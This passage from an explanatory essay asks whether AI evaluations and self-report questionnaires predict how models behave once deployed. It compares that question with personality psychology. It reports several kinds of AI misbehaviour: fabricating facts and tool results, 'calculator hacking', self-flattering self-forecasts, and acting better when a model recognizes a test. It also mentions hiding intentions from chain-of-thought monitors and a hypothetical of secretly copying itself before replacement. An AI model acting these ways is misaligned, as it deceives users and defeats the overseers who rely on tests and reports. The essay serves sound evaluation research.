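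However, the prompt is a confounder. Telling a model to be extremely talkative raises its extraversion score and also makes its posts more outgoing. The people in the comparison had no such instructions. The prompted level of a trait correlated with the questionnaire score at .80 or more in nearly all the models, and with the ratings of the posts at .68 to .82, depending on the model. If we take .9 and .75 as typical values, the prompt alone would produce a correlation of .9 × .75 ≈ .68 between scores and posts. This is a rough calculation, but it leaves little for the questionnaire to explain.

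A company could still use a questionnaire to check whether a persona prompt has affected how a model writes. But the result doesn't show that, when two models have no such prompt, the one with the higher extraversion score will write more outgoing posts. Most of the paper's other evidence of validity compares questionnaire scores with scores on other questionnaires, such as agreeableness with self-rated aggression.

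*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire scores with their behavior in tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. About 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52 percent were in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

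Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to the user. A persona prompt can therefore change how a model describes itself and the tone of its posts without changing a behavior that seems closely related.

### Asking about the exact behavior

Broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too, so the problem may be the questionnaire. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which holds that people's intention to do a particular thing predicts well whether they will do it. A Big Five question might be whether the model sees itself as cautious, while the more specific question is whether it intends to flip cards carefully when making risky decisions in a particular card game. In people,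 such intentions correlate with behavior at about .47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed .20.

The researchers gave 11 models four tasks. Two were the card game and the disagreement with a user. The third tested honesty by having the model state its confidence in an answer and then state it again on review. The fourth tested implicit bias by having the model match names from different social groups with good or bad words. Each model did each task under 27 combinations of randomness settings, random seeds and standing instructions, with two versions of the questions, for about 54 observations.

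The correlations were calculated within each model, so a positive correlation in the card game means that a model played more carefully in the runs where it stated a more careful intention. It doesn't show whether the model with the most careful answers also played the most carefully, which a customer choosing between models would want to know.

When a model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, the specific questions correlated with behavior at an average of .40 excluding implicit bias and .25 including it. The best Big Five traits reached only .06 to .07 on the same three tasks. Of 88 Big Five correlations, three were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

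Kocielnik and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the questions in one conversation and the task in another. The table's last column shows how closely a model's behavior in one set-up matched its behavior in the other.

| Task | Intention or attitude and behavior, same conversation | Intention or attitude and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
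| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Giving in to a user | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The correlation for giving in to a user disappeared. The models' stated intentions were still fairly similar in the two set-ups, with a correlation of .59, but their behavior was unrelated. The questions had apparently acted as a mild instruction that the model could still read during the task, an effect psychologists call priming. A marshmallow test would have the same problem if the child were asked to promise to wait just before it began. Ordinary users don't begin a conversation with a questionnaire, so the figures from separate conversations are the relevant ones for deployment.

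Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive overall correlation across separate conversations. Detailed personas made the models' stated intentions more consistent from one conversation to the next but didn't restore the link with behavior in any of the other nine.

In the implicit bias results, models made more stereotyped matches in the runs where they stated a stronger intention to be fair, and this held across conversations. The answers therefore contained information about behavior, but anyone who took them at face value would have predicted the opposite. A tester has to find out how answers relate to behavior before using them for a forecast.

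Specific questions also cover fewer situations. The tester has to know that a card game matters before asking the model how carefully it would play, and it may be just as easy to have the model play the game.

### Questionnaires and matching advice

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared 25 models on behavior closely matched to the questionnaire. They took statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from published questionnaires and turned them into statements about giving advice, such as recommending that a person who is upset with someone try to see the other side. For each of 155 such statements, they generated 16 requests for advice, each with one possible course of action that fit the statement and one that went against it. After three people checked each request, 2,262 remained.

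In one request, a user has five minutes to buy a trip to Iceland in a flash sale but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human raters preferred waiting, while Grok 4 recommended booking at once. The researchers left such one-sided cases out of their main comparison with the questionnaires and kept only requests on which fewer than 70 percent of raters agreed. They did this because a model might give the sensible answer to an easy question regardless of its general tendency.

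All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a rating of 4 out of 7 doesn't correspond to recommending the impulsive action half the time. The researchers also wrote the requests to make both actions tempting, so even a cautious adviser might often recommend the impulsive one.

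The rankings are more informative because they don't depend on matching the two scales. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not consistently predict the model's advice on that subject, and for several traits the relationship was negative. So closely matching the subject matter was not enough to make self-descriptions predictive. The behavior measured was still only advice, though, and a model that tells a user to buy the trip might not buy it when managing the user's money.

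### What other models already predict

Even an accurate self-description may contain no self-knowledge. Suppose a model predicts that it will abandon correct answers more often in philosophy than in arithmetic when a user objects. If every model follows this pattern, the prediction will be right, but the model could have made it from general knowledge about AI systems. To find out whether a self-description draws on self-knowledge, researchers have to compare it with a forecast made without consulting the model.

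*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) made this comparison with nine behavioral tests and 12 models, counting three leading models twice, with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar divided each test into conditions, such as school subjects in the test of whether a model gives in to a user, and measured how often each model showed the behavior in each condition. A forecast scored well if it predicted the conditions in which the behavior was more common. The table gives average correlations across models and tests.

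| Forecast | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Model's forecast for itself, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| Model's forecast for AI agents in general, from the same description | .16 |
| Model's forecast for itself, from its record in other conditions | .19 |
| Another model's forecast, from the same record | .28 |
| Model's forecast for itself, after seeing the exact test questions | .24 |
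| Model's forecast for AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | .28 |
| Average of other models' forecasts for themselves, after seeing the questions | .35 |
| Average of other models' measured behavior | .53 |

More information about the test improved the forecasts, but asking about the model itself did not. After a model saw the questions, its answers about itself predicted other models' behavior almost as well as its own (correlations of .25 and .27).

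The last row shows why the comparison is essential. If a model's forecasts correlated at .45 with the average behavior of other models, the shared pattern alone would produce a correlation of .53 × .45 = .24 with its own behavior. Forecasts by models that had seen the questions had the same correlation of .24, which might have been mistaken for self-knowledge in a study without this comparison. When Blandfort and Pawar controlled for other models' behavior, the partial correlation for these forecasts was only .12. For forecasts from a description alone, it was .04, too low to distinguish from zero. They note that earlier studies in which models' stated preferences predicted their behavior lacked such a baseline.

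Blandfort and Pawar don't treat .53 as a score that self-descriptions must beat. Getting it requires running the whole test on other models, and people ask for self-descriptions mainly when they can't run the test. The baseline is also useful for working out how much there is for a model to know about itself. They estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

1 − (r/c)²

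where r is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. If r is .6 and c is .9, the share is 1 − .44, or .56. It was about .04 for a capability test, since models mostly find the same subjects hard, and about .97 for tests of how agents follow a company's policies. Self-knowledge would be most valuable in the policy tests, but there the models' forecasts from a description correlated with their behavior at only .01 and .08.

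Some of the weakness comes from the form of the question. For instance, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to users 0 percent of the time in every subject. Because the forecast was the same for every subject, it couldn't identify the worse ones and counted as a correlation of zero. Asking models which of two situations would produce more of the behavior raised the average correlation from .04 to .22.

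Asking a model about itself also biases the answer in its favor. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Leading models were no better than smaller ones at describing themselves, although the data can't rule out a small improvement. Training models on records of their own behavior helped them predict that kind of behavior, but it also changed the behavior, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

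### Answering about a situation and acting in it

Many safety tests resemble questionnaires. They describe a scenario in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do or what is right. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such tests reveal little about how a model behaves as an agent, inside software that gives it tools. To predict an agent's behavior from the answers, one has to assume that they carry over from the bare model to the agent, and from the described situations to real ones. The paper mainly attacks the first assumption, on four grounds:

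- **Inputs.** A questionnaire might tell a model that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to piece this together from an email about a software update, lying among lunch plans and a fire safety policy.
- **Actions.** The questionnaire offers two or three choices. An agent builds its own plan from small steps, each of which may look harmless.
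- **Interaction.** An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts to them, while the questionnaire usually ends after one answer.
- **Processing.** The surrounding software gives the agent memory and prompts it to plan, which can change its decisions.

The wording of a scenario can also suggest the answer. An essay in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter discusses a test question in which a traveler is choosing between an elephant trek and an elephant sanctuary in Thailand. People who write about both are mostly animal advocates, so a model could recommend the sanctuary by continuing a familiar argument, even if it didn't recognize the question as a test. The same model might book an elephant ride without comment as part of a long itinerary.

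Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. They also cite an experiment in which standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. They call this evidence preliminary and accept that the question is still open.

The four differences don't settle the question either, because a test needn't resemble what it predicts. Waiting for a marshmallow doesn't resemble taking a math exam, but how long children waited correlated with their math scores. If every model behaved worse by a similar amount when acting as an agent, a questionnaire could still rank the models correctly, though the predicted rates would be wrong.

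The positive results don't answer the critique of questionnaires, though, because neither involved an agent with tools. Serapio-García and colleagues predicted the tone of short posts, and the remaining link in Kocielnik and colleagues' honesty task concerned statements of confidence. Blandfort and Pawar did include agents. When models forecast their own behavior after seeing the questions, the correlations averaged .31 over the five single-exchange tests and .14 over the four agent tests. This drop fits the critique, but the models saw only the opening of each agent task, and agents seem harder to predict by any method. The correlation with other models' behavior fell even more, from .69 to .26.

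### When asking is informative

Asking a model about itself predicts its behavior best when the question names a specific behavior and that behavior changes little from one conversation to another. Among the positive results, the honesty task comes closest to meeting these conditions, but its evidence is about variation within a model. The evidence for using self-descriptions to choose between models is worse. Self-ratings often ranked models wrongly in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study, and self-described responsiveness matched human ratings only weakly in Contreras's study.

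A tester can also use a model's answers to decide what to test. With a hundred possible scenarios and money for ten, even a correlation of .2 between answers and behavior would help in choosing the scenarios most likely to cause trouble. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest showing the model the actual scenarios and asking what capable AI agents in general would do, since this works about as well as asking the model about itself and the answers are less skewed by self-flattery. A harmful behavior should stay on the list of things to test even if the model says it would never do it.

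Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that questionnaires may be useful for assessing narrow risks in chat, where answering is the behavior of interest. For agents, they want evidence that the questionnaire detects what it is meant to measure. Researchers could train some models to have a known dangerous tendency, run them as agents to confirm that they show it, and see whether the questionnaire identifies them. Success would show that the questionnaire can detect the tendency in some models, but it could still miss a model that recognizes the test and hides the tendency.

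## Why many observations predict better than one

A single act or answer predicts poorly partly because many things besides the subject's disposition affect it. A child may be tired on the day of the marshmallow test, and a language model that picks its words partly at random may answer differently next time. Psychologists deal with this through aggregation, which means averaging many observations so that their separate errors partly cancel. How much this helps depends on what differs between observations.

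### Epstein's daily records

Seymour Epstein thought that both sides of the person–situation debate had relied too much on single acts. He was also unimpressed by the usual evidence for traits, warning that consistent self-reports are "a far cry from demonstrating that the behaviour itself is consistent," as Krahe recounts in *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*. His four studies, published in 1979, therefore covered behavior as well as self-ratings. Students recorded their feelings and actions daily for several weeks, other people rated them, and researchers counted things like late arrivals and erasures on written work. Epstein then compared each student's odd-numbered days with their even-numbered days.

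When Epstein compared one day with another, the correlations were usually below .30, Mischel's ceiling, but many were above .80 when he compared averages over about two weeks.

A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 predicts this kind of increase. If single observations correlate with each other at r, then an average of k observations correlates with another such average at

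kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If scores from two single days correlate at .25, a quarter of the variance comes from lasting differences between people and three quarters from whatever happened that day. Averaging 14 days leaves the lasting part unchanged but divides the daily part by 14. The correlation between two 14-day averages is therefore .25 / (.25 + .75/14), or .82, which matches the formula's result.

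The old tests of children's honesty are also weaker evidence against honesty as a trait than they seemed. Different tests correlated at about .23, but by the formula, an average of 14 such tests would correlate at about .81 with an average of 14 others.

Epstein's own results don't go that far, because he mostly averaged over days, and a student's days are much alike. Walter Mischel and Philip Peake made this objection in 1982, using observations of 63 students at Carleton College. They recorded 19 kinds of conscientious behavior, such as attending class and keeping a room neat. Averaging repeated observations of one behavior raised its correlation with itself over time from .29 to .65, but the average correlation between different behaviors rose only from .08 to .13. So repeated observations of a student's room would predict its later tidiness much better than they would predict class attendance.

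In reply, Epstein proposed averaging across different behaviors too. With a correlation of .13 between behaviors, an average of all 19 should correlate at about .74 with an average of 19 similar ones. Both sides' calculations were correct. Mischel and Peake showed that one kind of conscientious act barely predicts another, however carefully researchers measure them, while Epstein's reply concerns how conscientious a student is overall.

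In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Ed Diener and Randy Larsen (1984) collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 occasions in everyday life. People's responses on single occasions were seldom consistent from one situation to another, but their average responses in each situation mostly were. The reports covered feelings and thoughts as well as behavior, which may be why the averages agreed better than the specific acts at Carleton did.

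### The marshmallow children at 46

A later study of the Stanford preschoolers directly compared one observation with many. For *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification* (2019), Benjamin, Laibson, Mischel and colleagues wrote to the 156 former preschoolers whose current contact details they had. In 2012 and 2013, 113 people completed the online survey, at an average age of 46. The team used their answers to calculate 11 outcomes, including net worth, income, savings, credit card trouble, education, social standing and a set of forward-looking habits such as exercise and dental care.

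The team used two predictors. One was the waiting time at preschool, adjusted for the child's age and sex and for the version of the test. The other was an index of self-regulation that combined the waiting time with 85 questionnaire items on topics such as attention, coping and pursuing goals. Parents answered 23 of the items when the participants were about 17, and the participants answered 31 at about 27 and another 31 at about 37.

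Before calculating any correlations, the researchers registered a prediction that the average correlation would be .05 for waiting time and .15 for the index.

| Predictor | Average correlation with the 11 outcomes | Correlation with all outcomes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time at preschool | .02 | .13 |
| One questionnaire item | .07 | — |
| Index of 86 items | .19 | .43 |

Waiting time did not correlate significantly with any of the 11 outcomes. The standard error of the average correlation was .05, so the data rule out a strong link but not a true average of .10. The index correlated in the expected direction with 10 of the 11 outcomes, and significantly with six. Its strongest correlations were with forward-looking habits (.35), income (.32) and net worth (.31). Dropping waiting time, which had counted for a quarter of the index, raised the index's average correlation from .19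 to .20.

A habit of giving flattering answers is unlikely to be the main explanation for these correlations, though it could have produced some of them, because participants described their own self-control at 27 and 37 and reported their own finances. The items that parents answered when the participants were 17 had an average correlation of .08 with the outcomes, about the same as the participants' own answers at 27 (.07) and 37 (.08).

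Those three figures also surprised the researchers, who had expected measures taken closer to the outcome to predict it better. They also suspected that waiting time failed to predict outcomes because only 34 of the 113 participants had taken the diagnostic version of the test. Among those 34 the average correlation was .07, compared with −.01 for the rest, but the standard errors were .09 and .06, so the difference could easily be chance. When the team reanalyzed older data on body mass index from 164 of the Stanford children, waiting time correlated with it more strongly in the other versions (−.24) than in the diagnostic version (−.03). That difference could also be chance, but it makes the diagnostic version seem less special than the SAT results had suggested.

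The best-supported explanation is the number of observations. Taken at face value, the diagnostic version of the marshmallow test predicted midlife outcomes as well as an average questionnaire item did. That is respectable for a test that takes a few minutes at age four, because a parent who answers a questionnaire item about a teenager's concentration is drawing on years of observation. But a single item with a correlation of .07 is almost useless for forecasting.

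### How weak items make a stronger index

The increase from .07 to .19 is about what averaging should produce. Suppose that each of k items correlates with an outcome at v, and that the items correlate with one another at c on average. Their average then correlates with the outcome at

v√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

Adding items increases the numerator because each one contributes some information about the outcome, but it also increases the denominator because the items partly repeat one another. Benjamin and colleagues don't report the average correlation between their items, but .12 is a reasonable assumption for a varied set of questions. With 86 items and v = .07, the formula gives .07 × 9.27 / √11.2, or .19.

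The real index gave waiting time extra weight and sorted the questionnaire items into groups, so it was not a plain average. The agreement therefore shows only that averaging is enough to explain why the index predicted better than its parts.

With the same assumptions, ten items would reach a correlation of .15 with the outcomes, and an unlimited number would reach only .07/√.12, or .20. More questions of the same kind would therefore hardly have improved the forecast, though more varied ones might have. If the items had correlated with one another at .05 and predicted the outcomes equally well, the index of 86 would have reached .28. If they had correlated at .30, it would have reached only .13. An item that mostly repeats the others adds little to the prediction of something broader. This can seem backwards because psychologists usually take high correlations between items as a sign of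 a good questionnaire, but they are a sign of reliability, not of how well it predicts broader outcomes.

Averaging the outcomes helps for the same reason. A person's net worth at 46 depends partly on luck with inheritance, divorce and house prices, and much of that luck cancels out when net worth is averaged with education, savings and health habits. A correlation of .19 would rise to .43 when 11 outcomes are averaged if those outcomes correlate with each other at about .11. By the same formula, waiting time's correlation of .02 would rise only to .05. The observed correlation of .13 is higher, but its standard error is .10. The team made the comparisons with both the combined outcome and single items after seeing the main results, so they are weaker evidence than the registered predictions.

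The correlation of .43 is for predicting how well someone is doing overall, and the correlations are lower for specific outcomes such as credit card debt.

### Broad childhood measures in larger studies

The Stanford group was small and unusually privileged, and 97 percent of its members had a four-year college degree. The Dunedin study is a better test of whether broad measures predict adult life, though it never used the marshmallow test. It has followed about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. In *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (2011), Terrie Moffitt and colleagues combined nine measures of self-control taken between the ages of 3 and 11, using reports from observers, parents, teachers and the children themselves.

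Among the fifth of the Dunedin children with the least self-control, 43 percent had a criminal conviction by age 32, compared with 13 percent of the fifth with the most. Childhood self-control also predicted health and money problems, and these links remained after controlling for intelligence and family social class. Benjamin and colleagues found that a difference of one standard deviation in self-control went with an income difference of .24 standard deviations in the Dunedin group and .32 among the Stanford children, although only 29 percent of the Dunedin group had been to college.

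*Attention and Behavior Problems in Childhood Predict Adult Financial Status, Health, and Criminal Activity* (Koepp and colleagues, 2023) then repeated the Dunedin analysis with about 1,200 Americans and 16,500 Britons and largely found the same pattern. The American data came from the study that Tyler Watts and Greg Duncan had used for the marshmallow replication. Among the children in that study, waiting time at age four and a half had no detectable link with police contact by age 26, but the broad childhood measures did predict time in jail.

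The number of observations can't fully explain why the broad measures predicted better, because those measures also included aggression and restlessness at school, which are closer to adult crime than eating a marshmallow early is. The title of the 2023 paper calls the same mixture attention and behavior problems, not "self-control" as Moffitt does. People can disagree about what a broad measure measures even when it predicts well.

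### Rerunning a scenario and writing a new one

Testers of AI models can collect observations far more easily than psychologists can, and the easiest way is to run the same scenario again. Repetition reduces the noise from the model's random choice of words, but not the effect of having picked that scenario. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic shows this for a single model's average score. Extra answers to each question reduce only the uncertainty that comes from random answering, and the rest shrinks only with more questions.

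For a ranking of models, we can divide the variance of a single run's score into three parts. M comes from general differences between models, S from particular models reacting in their own way to particular scenarios, and N from chance differences between runs. If every model goes through s scenarios n times each, the ranking scores correlate with those from an equally large set of new scenarios at

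M / (M + S/s + N/(sn))

Both sources of error are divided by the number of scenarios, but only one is also divided by the number of runs. The table uses invented values (M = 1, S = 3, N = 6) and 100 total runs per model.

| How the 100 runs are divided | Correlation with a rerun of the same scenarios | Correlation with a set of new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 scenario, 100 times | .99 | .25 |
| 10 scenarios, 10 times each | .96 | .74 |
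| 100 scenarios, once each | .94 | .92 |

A tester who checks a test only by repeating it will prefer the first design, even though it is by far the worst at predicting anything else. Similarly, the students Mischel and Peake studied behaved consistently over time in ways that were only weakly related to their other behavior.

Bogdanov and colleagues ran their marshmallow game 84,540 times. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on how often the models took the early reward is about a quarter of a percentage point. A million more runs would reduce that margin without adding to what we know about how these models behave in other tasks.

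Rerunning a scenario is the right choice when the claim is about that scenario. A bank whose assistant handles the same kind of refund request thousands of times a day wants a precise rate for that request. Reruns also help measure N. If a model gives the same answer every time, a tester can run each scenario once and spend the rest of the money on new ones.

### How many kinds of scenario a ranking needs

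Capability tests can require surprisingly few questions. Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues reported in *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) that 100 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, an exam with about 14,000 questions, to within about two percentage points. But they were estimating the score on the same exam. Predicting behavior outside the test requires different kinds of scenarios, and the number needed depends on how well results agree across those kinds.

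The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate of how many contexts are needed. In Trhlik and colleagues' study, the rankings of nine models in any two of the five writing contexts correlated at .58 on average. According to the formula, an average over the five contexts should correlate at about .87 with an average over five others, and seven contexts would be enough to reach .90. For fear, where the correlation was only .20, reaching .90 would take 36 contexts. These numbers are very approximate because the study had only nine models, and the formula assumes that new contexts would differ from each other about as much as the five tested ones did. Still, they suggest that the number of scenarios needed depends on the behavior. Testers can run a pilot with a handful of contexts, measure the agreement for the behavior they care about, and calculate how many more they need.

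The number of scenarios in a test can overstate how many independent observations it provides. Software can turn one scenario into a hundred by changing the names and wording, but Trhlik and colleagues found that rewording affected a model's choices much less than changing the context did. A hundred variants of one story are therefore more like repeats of one scenario than a hundred new ones. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, 20 from each of five templates, and a model's reactions to scenarios from the same template correlate at .5. Kish's formula, used earlier for families of related models, divides the number of scenarios by 1 + .5 × 19 = 10.5, so the 100 scenarios provide about as much information as ten unrelated ones.

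Scenarios in which the behavior can't appear don't improve a test's predictions. Krahe makes this point about people, who may never act bravely because they are rarely in situations that call for bravery. If only 20 of the 500 scenarios in a dishonesty test gave the model any reason to lie, the test would effectively be 20 scenarios long. The other 480 would pull every model's average toward perfect honesty and make the models look more alike than they are.

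### Biases that all the scenarios share

Averaging cancels only errors that differ from one observation to the next. If a model recognizes every scenario as a test and behaves better because of it, an average over 10,000 scenarios will very precisely measure how it behaves when it recognizes a test. Similarly, if one AI judge that favors long answers grades every response, its bias will remain in the average.

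A bias shared across scenarios also makes a test look more reliable. Suppose that models' scores on any one scenario have a variance of 10, of which 1 comes from the disposition of interest, 1 from how readily each model recognizes a test, and 8 from factors specific to that scenario. If the disposition and the recognition are unrelated, scores on any two scenarios correlate at .2, because they share a fifth of their variance. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 100 scenarios has a reliability of .96. But the average correlates with the disposition at only 1/√2.08, or .69, which can't be seen from the reliability alone, and no number of scenarios can raise that correlation above .71.

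Varying the possible sources of bias helps. Testers can use different judges, take some scenarios from real conversations, and have several people who don't work together write the rest. Moffitt and colleagues had similar protection, because a teacher who disliked a child didn't influence the ratings from the child's parents or the observers. Benjamin and colleagues could check for flattering self-description only because some of their items came from parents.

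### Averages and single acts

A reliable average still predicts any single act only weakly. William Fleeson agrees with the situationists on this point in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004). If single days correlate at .25, as in the earlier figures for daily behavior, an average of 14 days predicts one further day at about .45. Even a perfect record of the person's whole life would predict it at only .50, the square root of .25.

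For many uses of AI, such as handling a million routine requests, the average matters most because the good and bad moments even out. But the average can mislead when a single act can do serious damage. For example, one model might make a harmless mistake in 5 of 1,000 scenarios, while another behaves perfectly in 999 but deletes a customer's files in the last one. Their average scores are 99.5 and 99.9 percent, so the more dangerous model ranks higher. Weighting each failure by its harm would fix the order, but only if the test included the scenario that triggers the deletion. A model that deletes files once in 20,000 conversations has about a 95 percent chance of completing 1,000 similar test conversations without deleting any.

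Testers can to some extent predict a rare, serious act from milder and more common ones when the same disposition underlies both, as the Dunedin researchers predicted convictions from restlessness and quarrels at school. Even then, 57 percent of the Dunedin children with the least self-control had no conviction by age 32, and convictions are far more common than the acts that worry AI developers most. If the serious act depends on one unusual trigger, as a child's aggression may depend on punishment and not on teasing, a model's average behavior elsewhere may not help predict it at all.

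## Checking test results against behavior in use

The only direct evidence that a test predicts behavior in deployment comes from comparing the test's results with that behavior. The marshmallow researchers had to wait decades to make that comparison, but an AI company can make it within weeks of a release.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI made this comparison for the GPT-5 models that reason before they answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the procedure:

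1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind that is on the list, an AI grader with fixed instructions labels the replies that show it. The share of labeled replies is the forecast.
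5. After the release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The list had 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty. One form of dishonesty was fabricating facts, in which a model presents something as true although its chain of thought indicates otherwise. Another was calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser while acting as though it had searched the web.

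The researchers measured the real rates in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, from March 12 to 26, 2026, and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at its real rates, and made the forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight.

### Predicting whether a behavior will become more common

OpenAI already had a test made of hard prompts, real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. If a new model fails on more of these prompts than the old one did, a reader might expect it to misbehave more in use. The prompts cover nine kinds of harmful content, so over three releases *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* could compare this test with simulated deployment in 27 cases.

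| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The simulation did much better on the large changes, which matter most, and about equally well on the small ones. But nobody can know before a release which changes will be large, so a company has to act on forecasts from both rows.

The hard prompts got six large changes wrong, three of them in support for extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. Part of the overall gap between the two methods therefore arose because the extremism prompts had become too easy. With so few cases, the rest of the gap is uncertain.

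### Predicting how common it will be

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and real rates correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviors were hundreds of times as common as others, so anyone who knew which ones were rare would get a high correlation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is a more useful figure.

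A forecast should also beat the simplest alternative, which is to assume the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but it was no better on average. The table gives the rates for six of the 20 behaviors, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
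| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To average over such different rates, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. For a rare behavior, a forecast of p when the real rate is q costs roughly

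q × ln(q/p) + p − q

which is zero when the forecast is exactly right. For invented tool results, the simulation's penalty is 0.2 per 100,000 and the old rate's is 97. For calculator hacking, the simulation's penalty is 73 and the old rate's only 17. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have been almost level overall.

This rule penalizes predicting ten times the real rate nearly five times as heavily as predicting a tenth of it. But for a company deciding whether a model is safe to release, the underestimate is usually the worse mistake.

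The researchers point out that the simulation was more accurate than the old rate on 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. But this split favors the simulation, because the old rate is necessarily off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. A better argument for the simulation is that it can warn of a change, whereas a forecast based on the old rate always predicts none.

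### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it replay its own conversations. This removed the difference in requests, so any remaining gap between simulated and real behavior that was larger than chance would explain had to come from the simulation.

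Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, including the one for calculator hacking, where the real rate was 21 times the forecast. If the simulation had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from ChatGPT's own software, and they have since corrected this.

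For a typical behavior, the real rate also varied more from week to week with one model than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may be due to OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The variation limits how accurate a forecast can be.

### What the preregistration revealed

The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. It then found mistakes in its figures, including one that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were.

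| Version | Behaviors on which the simulation beat the hard prompts | Probability of so good an overall result by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Registered March 6 | 7 of 9 | .13 |
| Registered April 20 | 8 of 9 | .006 |
| Corrected afterwards | 6 of 9 | .047 |

Only the March forecasts were complete before the release, and their advantage could easily be luck. The researchers say the final result shouldn't count as confirmation. Because the earlier versions are public, readers can see that the evidence is weaker than the last row alone suggests.

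### What replayed conversations leave out

Old conversations don't include uses that people invent only once a new model makes them possible. For example, if the next model can run a small business, nobody will have asked the current one to. The method also works one reply at a time, so it misses whatever develops as a user and the new model respond to each other. However, early trials with several replies didn't improve the forecasts.

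The study of ChatGPT use left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, programs that connect to the models directly, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to make improvements. The rates may differ in all of these.

This criterion is limited because the same AI grader produced both the forecasts and the "real" rates. If the grader misses some subtle deception, both will omit it and the forecast will still look accurate. OpenAI had validated the graders earlier, but several labels depend on reading the model's chain of thought and would become unreliable if future models hid their intentions there.

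Replayed conversations largely avoid evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified about 5 percent of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of the cases in every set of traditional tests.

Outside researchers can't use private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For each behavior, they ranked five OpenAI models by how often they showed it. These rankings correlated with the rankings from real use at .57 on average. For the behaviors most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. These short chats seem useful for predicting behavior in ordinary conversation but poor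 for predicting it in agents' work.

### Testing an agent together with its surroundings

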